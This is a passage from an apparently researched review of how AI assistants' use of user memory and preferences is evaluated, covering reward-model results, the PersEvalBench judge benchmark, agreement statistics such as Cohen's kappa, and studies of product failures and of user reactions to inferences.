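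Headings had the largest weight, 0.646, so a difference of one standard deviation in favour of the answer with memory multiplies the odds that the user prefers it by about 1.9. Length came next, at 0.571. The relevance of the memories to the question had a weight of 0.386, and unwarranted assumptions about the user counted against an answer, at −0.201. The features unrelated to memory predicted 67.0% of choices on their own, and the memory features predicted 62.5%. Users' apparent preferences about personalisation may therefore partly reflect layout, and comparing answers with the same length and number of headings would help separate the two.

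The gain over the 55.0% baseline also overstates how well the reward model judges memory. By the counts above, a rule based only on which model wrote the answers, choosing memory for Claude and GPT-5.2 but not for Gemini, would be right in 187 of the 291 cases (64.3%). The reward model's accuracy is 8.5 points higher than that.

The researchers note that 72.8% is close to the rate at which people agree with themselves. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, and those who had first chosen "much better" preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time. That figure comes from only 46 comparisons, so the true rate could be well above or below it. When people had first chosen "slightly better", they preferred the same answer only 58.6% of the time. Some disagreement between users and benchmarks is therefore unavoidable, because people's preferences can change within three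 days.

### Whether judges recognise the errors

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests the judges themselves, using 403 scenarios. Each scenario has a conversation of about 27 turns that covers two or three tasks and ends with a request. There are two possible answers to the request, one that uses the history properly and one with a planted error. The judge reads the conversation and one answer, without knowing which it is, and decides whether the answer is right, under-personalised or over-personalised.

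In one scenario, a user looking for a college course says it must be fully online because her working hours are unpredictable. Later, her employer gives her regular shifts, and she agrees that a mix of online and classroom teaching would now be fine. The flawed answer still recommends only online courses. In another scenario, a user who rents out a holiday home refuses to refund cancellations at peak times. When she later asks whether to check a restaurant's cancellation policy before booking dinner, the flawed answer brings up her own policy as a landlord.

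The planted errors fall into three groups. In 130 scenarios, the answer neglects something it should use, and in 151 it uses something it shouldn't. In the other 122, it relies on outdated information or gives a statement the wrong weight. Either error verdict counts as correct for this last group, because the answer neglects one statement and overuses another.

Two people judged 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions as the models. The first three columns show how often they recognised the planted error, and the last shows how often they found fault with a correct answer.

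| Judge | Under-personalised | Over-personalised | Outdated or wrongly weighted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of two) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

False alarms matter because a judge can find more errors just by flagging more answers. Over all 403 scenarios, Kimi K2.5 recognised 66.5% of the errors, but a judge that called every answer over-personalised would get 67.7% and would also reject every correct answer. On outdated information alone, recognition over all scenarios ranged from 25.8% for Qwen3-32B to 77.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Newer versions of all four models now exist. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but don't report its scores separately.

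People were far better than the models at noticing that an answer had neglected something, but no better at recognising over-personalisation, where they gave the expected verdict only slightly more than half the time. One reason could be that some of the planted errors are mild. In one, the assistant recommends a restaurant and compares the choice to the user's rule of never going to see tribute bands. The comparison is pointless, but a reader may not consider it harmful.

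The labels may also be stricter than ordinary readers. When the same two people independently decided whether each piece of information should be ignored, should guide the answer or had to be followed, they agreed 70.0% of the time. After they discussed their differences, 86.3% of their decisions matched the benchmark's. People mostly accept the benchmark's rules when they think about each piece of information separately, but they may not apply them while reading an answer.

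The models often detected a problem but misidentified it. They labelled 26.6% of the under-personalised answers as over-personalised. A developer who relied on such labels might make an assistant use preferences less when it should use them more.

When Liu and colleagues highlighted the relevant turns in the conversation, recognition rose by only 1.5 to 4 points in the four models with published scores, so finding those turns was not the main difficulty. Showing the correct and incorrect answers side by side helped much more, and the judges then picked the better one 89.0% of the time. When the judges instead scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, the correct answer scored higher in only 63.0% of pairs. Researchers could therefore get more reliable results by comparing answers, but they would need a good answer to compare with.

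A language model wrote the conversations and answers, including the planted errors. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 100 scenarios and found that 12 of the answers didn't contain the intended error. The researchers corrected those 12, but if the other 303 scenarios are flawed at the same rate, about 36 of them still have an answer without the intended error. The results for the 100 checked scenarios are therefore more reliable than those for the full set.

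### Why other benchmarks report better judges

The judges in BenchPreS and RPEval agreed closely with people, but they had easier questions to answer.

| Benchmark | What the judge decides | What determines whether the preference belongs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPreS | Whether a preference is visible in the message | Human labels | Agreed with a person on 88.67% of 300 cases |
| RPEval | How severe each type of error is, from 0 to 5 | A label given to the judge | Weighted kappa of 0.87 |
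| PersEvalBench | Whether the answer uses the history properly | The judge's own reading | Recognised 29% to 68% of planted errors in the 100 checked scenarios |

A judge model can check whether a letter to the tax office contains a joke by reading only the letter, but whether the joke belongs there also depends on who will read the letter, what the user wants from it and what she may have said since she asked for jokes. Yoon and colleagues had people decide whether applying a preference was appropriate, and Okite and colleagues gave PERG's judge only preferences already classed as relevant.

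The two agreement figures in the table are also on different scales. The 88.67% is the raw share of cases in which the judge and the person agreed, and some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the person each found the preference in two-thirds of the cases, chance agreement would be (2/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.56, and kappa would be about 0.75.

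RPEval's 0.87 is a quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. If the judge rates an error 3 and a person rates it 4, the penalty is one twenty-fifth of the penalty for a 0 against a 5. This suits a severity scale, but the kappa can be high even when there are many small disagreements. It also measures only how closely the judge and the annotators agreed about severity. Feng and colleagues describe the overall score as the degree to which the user's experience suffers, but the users are invented and the raters were not judging answers to their own questions.

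Even a good judge's mistakes matter when the rate being measured is low. If the judge in BenchPreS wrongly reported 11.3% of absent preferences as present and missed 11.3% of those that were present, GPT-5.2's misapplication rate of 41% would correspond to a true rate of about 38%. But the 12.8% that remained for Gemini 3 Pro after the selectivity instruction would correspond to only about 2%. The judge's real mistakes may not be so evenly balanced, so a researcher who wants to compare low rates should have people check those cases.

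PersEvalBench gives more reason for caution about tests such as OP-Bench and PRISK, in which the judge itself decides whether a personal reference was needless. Their questions are often easier to judge than those in PersEvalBench, because many have nothing to do with the user and the judge doesn't have to track changes over a long conversation. Harder cases, such as a relevant reference that carries too much weight, are more likely to be misjudged. In PersEvalBench, all four models with published scores did worse on errors about how much weight a statement deserved, or whether it carried over to another task, than on errors where the statement was out of date or about someone else.

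### Failures of a commercial assistant

The most direct evidence from a product comes from Feng and colleagues, who examined 100 failures of a widely used commercial assistant. They don't name the assistant, although some of them work at Huawei. The assistant's developers helped choose and summarise the cases. The researchers added 100 failures from RPEval and used all 200 to check and refine their list of error types.

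The cases show that such errors happen in a real product, but not how often. The failure rate would be 10% if the 100 failures came from 1,000 conversations, but 0.001% if they came from 10 million. The sample also may not show which errors are most common, because developers hear about some kinds more than others. A user is likely to complain about an odd remark, but she can't complain about a useful suggestion that the assistant left out because of her preferences.

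Feng and colleagues say that the patterns in RPEval are highly consistent with those in the product. The types of error match partly because the list of types was developed from cases in both sources. But with the same basic prompt, models handled 48.2% of the product's cases correctly and only 1.3% of the comparable RPEval cases. RPEval therefore seems much harder than the product's own failures, so its error rates would be a poor estimate of how often users run into problems.

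To estimate how often a model over-personalises its answers, a company could randomly sample conversations in which the model had access to preferences and ask the users whether the answers used them well. If 20 of 1,000 answers were over-personalised, the rate would be about 2%, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. Counting the answers that neglected relevant preferences would also show whether the rate was low only because the model made little use of memory.

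The company would also have to decide what counts as a failure. OpenAI says that custom instructions apply to all chats. Taken literally, this would make a joke in the tax letter correct if the user's instructions include a preference for jokes. Most users probably don't expect that, so their judgements would be a better standard than the literal wording.

### What users object to

Individual complaints show what can bother people, but not how common the problem is. When ChatGPT added a "Half Moon Bay" sign to the picture of Willison's dog, the location was correct, but he objected because he hadn't asked for it to be included.

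*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar objection from a small study. The researchers showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a language model had made about them from their own chat histories. For instance, a model might infer something about a user's health or her relationship with her manager from a request for help with a sick note. Participants were generally more curious than distressed, but most were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

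Some participants were uncomfortable because an inference was wrong or gave a distorted picture of them. Others accepted that an inference was correct but didn't want the system to use it or thought it wasn't worth knowing. Participants were more comfortable with the assistant's company using these inferences than with advertisers or other companies' apps doing so.

Monteiro and colleagues found that some participants wanted to correct or remove misleading inferences, while others were happy to keep an accurate one if they could restrict who used it. This suggests that users don't always want a memory deleted. A user who likes jokes may similarly want her assistant to remember this but keep jokes out of her letters. However, the study was about inferences rather than stated preferences, and participants judged the inferences themselves rather than answers based on them.
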